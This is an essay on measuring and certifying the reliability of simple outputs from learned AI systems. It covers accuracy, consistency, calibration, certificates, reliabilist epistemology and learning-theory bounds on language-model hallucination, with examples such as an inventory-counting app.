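# Reliability and Calibration of Elementary Outputs from Learned AI Systems, and Whether They Can Be Certified

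## What elementary outputs, reliability and certification mean

A learned AI system is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. Its developers adjust a very large set of internal numbers, called weights, until the program does well on a large collection of pictures or texts. An elementary output is a single simple judgment, such as a label, a count, the words on a sign or the year of a battle, that later steps take as given. Reliability research measures how often such judgments are wrong. Certification means trying to guarantee, before anyone checks the individual answers, that few of them will be wrong.

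Suppose a system counts the mugs in a photograph of a cupboard and passes the number to a second program, which orders enough new mugs to bring the stock up to twelve. If the cupboard holds nine mugs but the system counts twelve, the ordering program correctly subtracts twelve from twelve and orders none instead of three. No test of the ordering program would reveal the mistake, because that program receives only the count, not the photograph.

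*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) includes a test photograph of several coffee mugs, four of them without steam, and models from more than one developer give the wrong number. The team kept only starting prompts on which at least one model had failed, so this example shows that current models still make such counting errors, but it doesn't show how common they are.

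Starbucks tried something close to the mug counter on a large scale. From September 2025, employees in its North American coffeehouses held a tablet up to the storage shelves, and an app from the startup NomadGo counted the milk and syrup. NomadGo advertised 99% accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *Starbucks Scraps AI Inventory Tool After Counting Errors*. A shift supervisor interviewed by Rogelberg (2026), in *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*, described how deliveries inherited the app's errors. When the app overcounted a product that was running low, the store did not receive enough of it. Starbucks had earlier said that the app improved product availability, but retired it in May 2026, saying that it wanted to standardise counting. The complaints show that miscounts affected deliveries, but they are not enough to calculate an error rate.

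Facts get passed along in the same way. A language model, a system trained on text to produce more text, sometimes states a plausible falsehood as fact, which researchers call a hallucination. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government. The report contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, apparently produced by an AI system. Any argument in it that relied on those references was unsupported.

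### Accuracy, consistency, calibration and robustness

"Reliable" can mean several different things about a mug counter, and a counter can have one of these properties while lacking another.

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are right, and the error rate is the share that are wrong. An international standard, quoted in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) by NIST, the US standards institute, defines accuracy as closeness to the true values "or the values accepted as being true". The second half of that definition matters because testers mark outputs against an answer key, a set of reference answers, and these keys contain errors. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) dropped 24 of 50 airline tasks from a customer-service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions.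 The same models' measured accuracy was significantly higher on the remaining 26.

Consistency is how much a system's results agree across repeated attempts at the same task. Suppose two counters each process the same 100 photographs five times. The steady counter gets the same 90 right and the same ten wrong every time. The erratic counter has a 90% chance of being right on any attempt at any photograph. Both are 90% accurate. Researchers distinguish them with two scores. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all k. With five attempts, the steady counter scores 90% on both, while the erratic counter scores almost 100% on pass@5 and about 59% (0.9⁵) on pass^5.

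It isn't obvious which of the two a shop should prefer. Recounting exposes many of the erratic counter's mistakes, because its answers disagree, but none of the steady counter's. Published definitions differ on whether to penalize mistakes that repeat every time. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency as the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The score is 1 when p is 0 or 1, and 0 when p is one half. The steady counter therefore scores 1 despite its ten permanent mistakes, and the erratic counter scores 0.64. Kelly and colleagues use "reliability" for consistently *correct* outputs, and the steady counter loses ten points on their pass^k score for those ten photographs.

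Real systems show the same split. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises a 2026 publication on the statistics of AI testing, describes a group of language models that averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks. One task was solving word problems about small tables of data, and the other was judging whether logical arguments are valid. The average does not reveal that the models were more likely on the logic task to get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, while on the table problems more of the variation lay between one question and another.

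Confidence is the probability that a system assigns to its own answer being right, whether it states that probability in words or a researcher reads it from the system's internal numbers. A system is calibrated when its confidence matches its results, so 90% of the answers given 90% confidence are correct. If the steady counter and the erratic counter both attach 90% to every answer, both are perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers. That requires a separate property called discrimination, which means that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that calibration had improved noticeably in the recent ones. Discrimination had not improved noticeably on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve web browsing and handling files, and some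 of the newest models did worse. Those tasks take many steps, so the result is at best suggestive about single counts or readings.

Robustness means that performance holds up when the input changes in a way that should not matter, such as a slightly darker photograph or a reworded question. A counter can be accurate, consistent and calibrated on photographs taken from one angle but perform badly when the employee stands a step to the left. A simple measure of robustness divides accuracy after the change by accuracy before it, so a counter that falls from 90% to 72% in dim light scores 0.8. In the same experiments, most models coped well with simulated technical faults, such as a tool that failed to respond, but many still did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions.

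Rabanser and colleagues treat these properties as independent of raw capability. I find that claim too strong for consistency, and other readers would too.

A counter that is right on 98% of all attempts scores at least 0.92 on the measure, however its errors are distributed. Robustness has no such guaranteed minimum, because even a perfect score on familiar photographs does not guarantee any level of performance on unfamiliar ones.

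### What a certificate contains

A certificate is a stated guarantee about outputs, together with the assumptions and scope under which the guarantee holds. A certificate for the mug counter might state that, on photographs drawn at random from the stockrooms of these stores, this version of the counter gives a wrong number at most 1% of the time, with 95% statistical confidence. The output class, which is the set of outputs the claim covers, is mug counts. The input distribution is the stockroom photographs, in the proportions in which they occur. The bound on the error rate is 1%.

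The 95% statistical confidence describes the testing procedure. Suppose that the tester draws 300 photographs at random and certifies the counter only if it makes no errors on them. If the true error rate were 1%, the probability of finding no errors would be 0.99 to the power 300, or about 4.9%, and it would be lower for a worse counter. A counter with an error rate of 1% or more would therefore pass the test at most about one time in twenty. This confidence is unrelated to the confidence that the counter attaches to an answer.

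Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, build certificates of this kind for language models and for models that take in images. Their method draws independent prompts from a distribution that a programmer specifies, counts the acceptable responses and computes an interval for the true rate. For driving scenes with a right turn in the rain, they found that the model Qwen-VL gave incorrect or unsafe responses with a probability of at least 90%. That bound applies to scenes drawn from the specified distribution, which may not match real wet roads.

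Benchmark scores are usually reported without specifying the distribution of questions they apply to. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample, and two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy. A certificate for a class requires generalized accuracy. Someone must also choose the class. A narrow class ("unstacked mugs in good light") is easier to certify than a broad one, and the choice raises a philosophical problem of its own.

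A guarantee also depends on its assumptions. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives a bound for language models that judge the safety of other models' responses. The bound requires that the model producing those responses keep the same weights, standing instructions and procedure for choosing words, and that the prompts keep coming from the same distribution. A change in use that alters that distribution requires computing the bound again.

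Even a mathematical proof, which needs no sampling, has a boundary of this sort. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) proves that certain small reasoning components attached to language models never answer yes when the right answer is no, whatever the size of the problem. The proofs take the component's input bits as given. The language model sets those bits by reading the text. That reading is the elementary output, and how well the model does it still has to be measured.

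A certificate can also be true and nearly useless. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes empirical reliability, achieved by best-effort methods without a guarantee, from certified reliability, which has a formal guarantee. The main example of certified reliability is conformal prediction, a technique that returns a set of candidate answers instead of one. Its guarantee concerns coverage, the probability that the set contains the true answer. With a poor model, the sets become uninformative. For example, the ordering program can't use a prediction of "between zero and forty mugs", even if it is right 99% of the time.

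### Distribution shift and abstention

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to test a system and the inputs it receives in use. It can change the error rate even when the system stays the same. Suppose a system that counts items on shelves is wrong on 1% of shelves without reflections and 20% of shelves with them. If one shelf in twenty has reflections, the overall error rate is just under 2%. If half of them do, the rate is 10.5%.

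The Starbucks app seems to have had this problem. The technology news site GeekWire, relaying a Fast Company investigation, reported that the 99% accuracy came from controlled tests and that shiny refrigerators in real stores doubled the app's milk count. The app needed up to six weeks of retraining for new holiday cups and packaging, and its developers sometimes learned of these only once they were on the shelves. Such changes make a lasting certificate difficult. Without retraining, the counter's inputs drift away from the tested distribution, but retraining produces a different counter, and Pan and colleagues hold that evidence from an earlier configuration may no longer be valid after such a change.

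Abstention means declining to answer, for example by replying "I don't know" or handing the photograph to a person. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) has the system answer when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise defer to a human. The error rate then covers only the answers given, so it means little without the answer rate, the share of questions that the system answers. Eight errors in 800 answers is an error rate of 1%, but if there were 1,000 questions, a person still has to answer the other 200. Pan and colleagues count abstention as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported. That seems right as long as the answer rate is reported with the error rate, since a system that always abstains makes no errors.

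### Certifying a system, a class or a single output

The certificates described so far cover a class of outputs. They allow some errors without identifying which outputs are wrong. For example, if a certificate bounds the error rate of mug counts at 1%, today's count could still be wrong.

Certifying one output means showing that this particular answer is correct. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes conventional algorithms that make this possible by returning, with each answer, a witness that a separate checker can test. For example, an algorithm that finds the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 returns 6 along with the numbers −1 and 3. The checker confirms that 6 divides both 48 and 18, and that −1 × 48 + 3 × 18 = 6. Any common divisor of 48 and 18 must divide the left side of that equation, so it must also divide 6 and can't be larger than 6.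 The user doesn't need to trust the algorithm. A mug count has no witness of this kind. The counter could draw a box around each mug, but a checker would have to recognise mugs to test the boxes, which was the original task.

One design can offer both sorts of guarantee. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes self-proving models, which must prove each answer to a fixed checking procedure. The protection against false answers is meant to hold whatever model is used, while the rate at which a given model passes the check is measured over an input distribution. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) adds that some related methods prove properties other than correctness. For instance, a proof that a particular model produced a particular count doesn't show that the count is right.

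Certifying a system takes more work, because the system includes everything around the model. The standard that NIST quotes defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Aviation sets targets for whole systems, and Rabanser and colleagues cite one of a single catastrophic error per billion flight hours. GeekWire also reported that spotty Wi-Fi wiped out Starbucks' counts in the middle of a scan, so a certified counter alone would not have made that system reliable by NIST's quoted definition. Conversely, a system can work with a mediocre counter if a person checks its numbers before the order goes out.

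A claim that an AI system is "certified" means very little until we know what the certificate covers. For the simple judgments on which larger conclusions rest, we need to know which outputs are reliable enough to build on, how anyone knows that, and what anyone can guarantee about the next answer, which nobody has checked.

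## Philosophical arguments about trusting a fallible source

Suppose someone believes that a cupboard holds seven mugs because an app displays "7". We can ask why they trust the app, and if they answer that it did well in tests, we can ask why they trust the tests. Philosophers call this the regress problem. The chain of reasons can go on forever, loop back on itself, or stop at basic beliefs, which need no support from other beliefs. Foundationalists hold that it stops at basic beliefs, and they often give reports of plain observation, such as "this is green", as examples.

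In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars argued that observation reports can't be credible on their own. He agreed that some statements must have a credibility that doesn't come from other statements, and that observation reports seem to be among them. But he also required that the words "this is green", spoken in normal light, be a reliable sign of something green, and that the speaker *know* that they are. So even the simplest report depends on general knowledge about when reports of that kind are right.

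This seems to start a new regress, because the speaker could only have learned that general fact from earlier observations. Sellars's answer was that the early reports didn't have to be knowledge when the speaker made them. A child says "green" at the right moments without yet knowing that anything is green, and later, as an adult, remembers those moments as evidence. Testing a mug counter is similar. Its first thousand counts don't at first justify any belief about mugs, but once someone has compared them with hand counts, they become evidence about the next count.

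### Reliability that nobody has to prove

Many philosophers thought Sellars's requirement was too strong. A thermometer indicates the temperature without any knowledge of its own reliability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Armstrong based a theory on this comparison in 1973. On his theory, a belief that doesn't rest on inference counts as knowledge if it has properties that guarantee its truth through laws of nature.

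*What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979) gives the best-known version of the idea, called process reliabilism. On this view, a belief is justified if the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs. Perception and memory usually qualify, while guesswork and wishful thinking don't. The believer doesn't have to show that the process is reliable. Someone who learned a date from excellent evidence and has since forgotten the evidence can still be justified in their belief about the date, even if they can't defend it.

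Goldman doesn't require perfection and declines to name a minimum success rate. He sets a different standard for processes that start from other beliefs, such as reasoning. Because reasoning can't be expected to give true conclusions from false premises, it only has to be conditionally reliable, meaning that its conclusions are mostly true when its premises are. The premises must also be justified. The ordering program that subtracts the mug count from twelve is perfectly reliable in this conditional sense, but if the count came from an unreliable counter, a manager isn't justified in believing the program's answer.

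Reliabilism suits learned AI systems because their users can rarely explain an output but can often find out how frequently similar outputs are right. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people in general already take a reliabilist view of machine learning without saying so. The first difficulty is deciding which outputs count as similar.

### One count, several error rates

A single run of a process on one photograph is either right or wrong, so only a *type* of process can have an error rate. Every run belongs to many types.

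Suppose the app reports seven mugs from a photograph that really does show seven, one of them half hidden behind a milk jug. Its developers have tested it on 1,000 photographs, with these invented results:

| | Nothing hidden | Some objects partly hidden | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under ten objects | 6 wrong of 500 | 12 wrong of 100 | 18 wrong of 600 (3%) |
| Ten or more objects | 34 wrong of 300 | 48 wrong of 100 | 82 wrong of 400 (20.5%) |
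| All photographs | 40 wrong of 800 (5%) | 60 wrong of 200 (30%) | 100 wrong of 1,000 (10%) |

This count has an error rate of 10% if it is described as "counting", 3% as "counting under ten objects", 30% as "counting partly hidden objects", and 12% as "counting under ten partly hidden objects". All four figures are correct, but a shop that accepts error rates up to 5% would accept the count under the second description and reject it under the other three. If the description is so specific that it fits only this photograph, the error rate is either 0% or 100%, a difficulty that Goldman himself raised.

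Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, turned this into a general attack. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. Her belief comes from a visual process, a process of judging trees by leaf shape, and a process of identifying trees behind a solid obstruction, since window glass is solid. The reliabilist has to say which of these must be reliable for her belief to be justified. Conee and Feldman ask for a principled rule rather than a choice made case by case. The rule must give sensible verdicts, and it can't presuppose the answer by picking types like "belief based on adequate evidence". Without a rule, they say, reliabilism is as uninformative as the theory that the winner of a horse race is always a horse of "the suitable type".

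Everyday categories don't give us a rule for choosing which type of process to assess for reliability. A quick glance is enough to know that there is a tree in the yard, but not to know how many leaves it has, so "quick glance" covers both excellent and terrible beliefs. Specifying that the view is close, unobstructed and in bright sun helps, but the quality of the beliefs still varies with the viewer's experience and sobriety. Scientific categories don't supply a rule either, because a single act of seeing is an electrochemical process, a perceptual process and a visual process at once. According to PhilArchive's overview of the debate, it is still undecided whether any proposed solution works. Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, argues that the mathematics of updating probabilities on evidence can solve some of reliabilism's most pressing problems.

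A tester is in a better position than the philosopher, because the tester can name a class in the certificate in advance, and the certificate is then true or false of that class. This doesn't settle which certificate the shop should consult. Naturally, the shop should use the narrowest class with decent evidence, which here gives the 12% figure. But that figure comes from only 100 test photographs, and dividing them again by lighting and camera angle would soon leave a handful in each group.

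Another problem matters more in practice. A class helps a user decide whether to trust an output only if the user can tell, without relying on the output, that it belongs to the class. "Counting under ten objects" is defined by the true number of objects, so a shop that sees only the output "7" can't tell whether the class applies. The shelf might hold eleven. The 3% figure is therefore useful only to someone who already knows roughly how many objects there are.

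### A gauge that vouches for itself

Reliabilism lets people trust a source before they have evidence that it is reliable. Critics reply that this makes evidence of reliability too easy to get. Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* retells the standard counterexample, which Jonathan Vogel published in 2000. Roxanne reads her car's fuel gauge every day and believes what it says. The gauge is reliable, but she has never checked it and has no evidence about whether it is reliable.

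Suppose a driver's fuel gauge reads "full" on Monday, and she believes on that basis that the tank is full. She compares this belief with the reading and concludes that the gauge was right. After ten days she has counted ten correct readings out of ten, and she infers that the gauge is reliable. If the gauge is in fact reliable, then reading it is a reliable process, and her later steps seem reliable too. Under reliabilism her conclusion therefore appears justified, although she has never tested the gauge. Philosophers call this procedure bootstrapping.

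Suppose Roxanne starts with even odds that the gauge works. Her comparison would produce a match every day whether the gauge worked or not, so after ten matches the odds are still even. Now suppose she checks the gauge against a dipstick instead. If a working gauge matches the dipstick on 90% of days and a broken one on 25%, each match multiplies the odds by 3.6. Five matches at different fuel levels bring the odds to about 600 to one, provided chance mismatches on one day don't affect the next. Titelbaum calls a test like Roxanne's original comparison a no-lose investigation, because it could only ever support the gauge.

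Stewart Cohen has pressed the same objection since 2002, using colour vision. *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* lays out the reasoning: this card looks red, so it is red, so it is the way it looks, and so on through the pack. Cohen allows that stable colours are a little evidence of reliability, since colours that kept changing would be a bad sign. But a person to whom red things always look green would also pass this test. The steady counter would likewise pass a recount by repeating the same mistakes.

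William Alston had described the wider problem in 1986 under the name epistemic circularity. An argument that sense perception is reliable will draw on things people have perceived. Anyone who accepts its premises is therefore already relying on perception, although the argument isn't logically circular, since its conclusion isn't one of those premises. Alston thought that such an argument could still justify its conclusion if perception is in fact reliable. This offers little reassurance, because a believer in crystal balls can construct an argument of the same form, and the form alone doesn't show which source is reliable.

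Philosophers disagree about where Roxanne goes wrong. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) holds that modest restrictions on the type of reasoning she uses are enough to save reliabilism. Barnett thinks she goes wrong at the beginning, because nobody may appeal to a questionable source on any matter, including its own reliability. If that is right, Roxanne shouldn't have believed that the tank was full on Monday. This view is close to Sellars's, and reliabilists can't easily accept it. Kallestrup (2012), in *Bootstrap and rollback*, describes them as committed to basic knowledge, which is knowledge that people get from a reliable process before they know that the process is reliable.

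The dispute matters less than it seems when deciding whether to build on a system's outputs, because both sides agree that reading the gauge for ten days does not test its reliability.

### Checks without a prior standard

The obvious reply to bootstrapping is to use an independent check, such as a dipstick, which is progress if the check is more reliable than the original source. We still have to trust the dipstick, which can also be wrong, and whatever source gave us the figures of 90% and 25%. For example, a person who takes the mugs out of the cupboard and counts them on a table can make mistakes, but is much less likely to than a camera.

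A second reply is to give no source special status and look for coherence among the sources. If the fuel gauge, the dipstick and the amount the pump delivers all agree, the simplest explanation is that they all track the fuel. This reasoning requires each source to be at least slightly informative by itself, since pure guesses agree only by luck. It also requires their errors to have separate causes. A gauge and a dashboard range display that use the same sensor will still agree when it fails, and AI models with similar training can share mistakes in the same way.

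The history of the thermometer, which Hasok Chang tells in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), shows how much coherence can achieve. To check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, an experimenter needs to know the true temperature at each step, but at first nobody had a thermometer that had already been checked. People began with touch, and accepted simple devices that showed "hotter" or "colder" because these mostly agreed with it. They then used the devices to correct touch, for instance when lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand. Next they added numbers, fixed by the freezing and boiling of water. The boiling point turned out to vary with air pressure and the vessel, so experimenters had to improve the fixed points as well. Chang calls this process of starting from one standard and using it to develop a better one, which then corrects the first, epistemic iteration.

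Thermometers filled with different fluids still gave different readings between the fixed points. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to choose among them without assuming a theory of heat. He required that thermometers of one type agree even when their construction varied. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass gave increasingly different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled at different densities agreed well.

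Regnault's consistency test resembles bootstrapping, the supposedly worthless practice of trusting a gauge because it agrees with itself. But a thermometer could fail Regnault's test, and mercury thermometers did. The test could not prove air thermometers right, since all of them might have been off in the same direction. Trust in air thermometers also came from their fit with everything else physicists were learning about heat.

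Mug counts are easier to check than temperature in one respect, because a person can usually establish how many mugs are in the cupboard. Iteration is still useful when the answer key may contain errors. When a system disagrees with the key, sometimes the key is wrong, and correcting it gives the next test a better standard. Thermometer makers had a big advantage, however, because mercury behaved the same way from one decade to the next, whereas retraining a mug-counting system makes it a new instrument.

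### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations. They start from what the philosopher Paul Humphreys called epistemic opacity, which means that a simulation runs through too many steps for any human to inspect them all. If justification required inspecting every step, nobody could justifiably believe the result. On their view, computational reliabilism, a belief about the result is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation, whether or not anyone has inspected the steps.

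Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek want reasons for thinking the simulation reliable, and reasons for trusting the methods that supply them. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated is worthless if its random starting positions come from a generator that isn't random. Durán and Formanek name four sources of reliability. Verification and validation establish that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. Robustness analysis tests whether differently built models give the same result. The third source is a record of past successes and failures, and the fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself. They say in a footnote that they can't answer where this chain of reliable methods ends, so the regress that reliabilism was meant to stop returns for the methods used to show that the simulation is reliable.

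The list also fits simulations better than it fits learned systems. No equation defines "mug", so a counter cannot be verified against one, and judging its reliability depends much more on measured results and past record. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning but holds that measured accuracy is not enough by itself. His example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort over 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954. When they retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original labels matched some real pattern in the photographs. Durán maintains that this output does not justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal, because no scientific understanding of crime went into the system.

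The verdict is surely right, but the example proves less than it seems to. The 0.954 score is an AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random "criminal" photograph above a random "non-criminal" one. It doesn't determine the share of correct labels, so Durán is wrong to read it as being correct about 95% of the time. More importantly, the test covered one collection of photographs in which "criminal" meant convicted or wanted. A plain reliabilist can reject the output by denying that the result carries over to people in the street. On that reading, the difficulty is the generality problem, the question of which class of cases to measure reliability over, and accuracy in the right class might still be enough.

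Humphreys raised a different objection, that some errors are so bad that a low error rate doesn't excuse them. If a face-matching system with a superb record wrongly places an innocent person at a crime scene, Humphreys thinks we should stop calling it reliable, even though its error rate has barely changed. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) answers that this depends on whether the error was random. If the same error recurs when the system is run again under similar conditions, it is almost certainly systematic, and the next step is to look for the missing or mistaken ground for trust. For example, the drug-monitoring system NarxCare flagged a patient as a drug abuser because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name, a possibility nobody had considered when judging the system reliable.

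This is a sensible way to learn from disasters, but it offers little protection against the first one. The Ariane 5 rocket failed about 37 seconds after launch because software reused from Ariane 4 tried to store a number too large for its format, and nobody can rerun a launch. Durán concedes that a launch can't be rerun and treats the case as one of trust based on the wrong grounds. That is true, but it was hard to see before the launch. The objection also applies to error rates generally, because they ignore severity and count a misread price tag and a misread dosage as one error each.

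Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, doubts that the theory can ignore a machine's internal workings. One of his three challenges is that internal features may be indispensable to an artefact's reliability. The other two concern the opacity of errors and how warrant passes from the sources of reliability to the results.

### Instruments, witnesses or neither

A fuel gauge is clearly an instrument, but a language model answers in sentences, as a witness would. Philosophers use the term "testimony" for believing something on a speaker's word. Whether a source is a witness or an instrument affects what can count as a reason to trust it. A witness can vouch for a claim and take the blame if it is false, while the only reasons to trust an instrument are its record and how it was built.

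Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, deny that machines can be witnesses. They argue that asserting something is an action for which the speaker is responsible, and that nobody can hold a machine responsible for its actions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models plausibly have no such intentions. Yet they accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from the outputs. People can likewise learn from a gauge, which has no intentions either.

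Others take positions in between. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, proposes a separate category of "technology-based beliefs", and *Chatting with Bots* calls chatbots "proto-assertors". Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, defends a kind of "technological testimony" that isn't defined by human standards. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a 2026 thesis, suggests treating AI systems as if they were human witnesses, but only as a model for deciding when to defer to them.

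The label matters little for a mug count, because the shop needs the error rate either way. For stated facts, the origin of the words may affect which errors to expect. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model inherits the texts that human testimony has produced, but not a witness's standing. It predicts that training preserves the broad patterns of a practice more consistently than details such as who said something, where it came from and the exact wording. The invented references in Deloitte's report fit that prediction, though one report is weak evidence for it.

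The same work discusses Ruyant's 2026 proposal that chatbot outputs are props in a game of make-believe. Ruyant grants that the text stops being mere fiction when people adopt it as their own news, email or scientific prose. Deloitte did this when it put its name on the report, and it could then be held to account as a witness.

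## Theory: which errors learning makes unavoidable

Measuring a system's error rate isn't enough to determine whether a better system could have avoided the errors. Learning theory, the mathematics of what a program can infer from examples, can sometimes answer this question because its theorems apply to every program that learns under given conditions. For language models, the best-known result concerns errors that remain even when every sentence in the training data is true.

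Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its weights until it predicts the text in a huge collection well. The resulting model assigns a probability to every possible text and generates text by sampling from this distribution. In post-training, developers change the model's behaviour, partly to reduce false statements. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved a lower limit on the errors that a model makes after pretraining.

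### Why writing is at least as hard as judging

The proof compares generating text with a task that seems easier, judging whether a finished text is valid. It divides a large set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. Texts that admit ignorance, such as "I don't know Zdan's birthday", count as valid. The "is it valid?" problem is to sort valid texts from errors in a test set. Half of the test set comes from the same source as the training data, which contains only valid texts. The other half is picked at random from E, with every error equally likely.

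Any language model can serve as a sorter. The rule is to accept a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set, and to reject it otherwise. According to Theorem 1, every model satisfies

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of test texts that the rule sorts wrongly. |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that the rule accepts and the share of the source text that it accepts.

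Suppose the set consists of birthday statements about 100 people. With 365 possible dates per person, there are 36,500 statements, of which 100 are true and 36,400 false. The source mentions everyone equally often, but the training data cover only 80 people. A calibrated model gives each of the 80 known birthdays a probability of 1% and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the 7,300 possible statements about the other 20 people. Each of those statements gets a probability slightly below 1/36,400, so the rule rejects them all, including 20 true ones. These 20 make up 20% of the source and therefore 10% of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. δ is zero and |V|/|E| is about 0.3%. By the theorem, at least 19.7% of the model's statements are false. The actual figure is 19.9%, because 364 of every 365 guesses about the other 20 people are wrong.

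The general proof treats the rule's two kinds of mistake separately. If the rule accepts an error, the model generates that error with probability above 1/|E|, but the error makes up only half of 1/|E| of the test. The model's error rate therefore rises at least twice as much as the sorting error. If the rule rejects valid texts that make up 20% of the source, about 20% of a calibrated model's output must still be texts with probabilities of at most 1/|E|. At most |V| of those texts are valid, so they account for very little of that output, and the rest must be errors. A calibrated model that rarely generates errors would therefore also be a good sorter, so no calibrated model can generate reliably if no sorter can do well.

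Some models never make errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gives two examples: a model that always replies "I don't know", and one that repeats a random training text. The theorem allows both because their δ is large. In the birthday example, a model that only repeats the 80 known birthdays produces only statements that make up 80% of the source, so its δ is 20% and the theorem no longer sets a lower limit on its errors.

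Pretraining tends to make δ small. It minimises a loss that is high when the model gives low probabilities to texts that occur. If the model gave the accepted texts too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would reduce the loss, so a flexible model at a minimum of the loss should have a δ near zero. A small δ is a weak kind of calibration, since a model that gives every text the same probability also has a δ of zero, although it has learned nothing. It also differs from calibration of a model's confidence in its answers, because δ compares the model's output with the source text.

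### Spelling, letter counts and birthdays

The comparison with sorting helps separate errors by cause. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, so a good model can tell "Greetings" from "Greatings", and the theorem doesn't imply that it must misspell anything.

Letter counts also follow a pattern, but a model may represent the problem badly because language models process text in tokens, chunks that often contain several letters. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The right answer is one, but the model answered "2" or "3" every time.

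Trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, show how a poor representation can make errors unavoidable. They predict each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", the next words should be "her mind", and after "He lost it and was completely out of", they should be "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it must give both endings the same probabilities. If the two beginnings are equally common, at least half of its endings are wrong, however much text it is trained on. A model that uses the whole sentence does not have this limit.

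Birthdays have no pattern, so knowing a million other people's birthdays doesn't help anyone work out a stranger's. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Facts that appear once

For facts without a pattern, the number that appear exactly once in the training data gives a limit that developers can estimate. Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one right answer, which chance picks from a list of possible answers, independently of all other questions. Let N be the number of training examples, and let the singleton rate, sr, be the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by N. Theorem 3 states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

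err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, 364 for birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The approximation is rough when there is little training data. With a million training examples, the √N term alone subtracts almost 12 percentage points, and the guaranteed minimum is 7.7%. With 100 million examples, the minimum is 18%. Both minimums assume that δ is zero.

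The share of training examples whose fact appears only once estimates how often the next fact from the same source will be one that the training data never mentioned. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, and it works because if we remove one training example at random and treat it as the next to arrive, its fact is new to the remaining data exactly when that fact appeared once in the full set.

The rest of the proof is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Because the training data contain no information about the missing answers, the proof can treat them as if they were drawn at random after training. No learner can do better than chance on them. The supplement also describes a calibrated learner that memorises every answer it has seen and otherwise guesses at random, or abstains as often as the source does. Its error rate is close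 to the singleton rate, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum error rate for calibrated models in general.

The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. Suppose the training data mentions 200 people's birthdays once each and 40 celebrities' birthdays 20 times each, for a total of 1,000 mentions. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%, although 200 of the 240 people, or 83%, appear only once. The limit applies to questions that come up in the same proportions as in the training data, where celebrities dominate. The error rate is likely to be much higher for users who ask mainly about obscure people.

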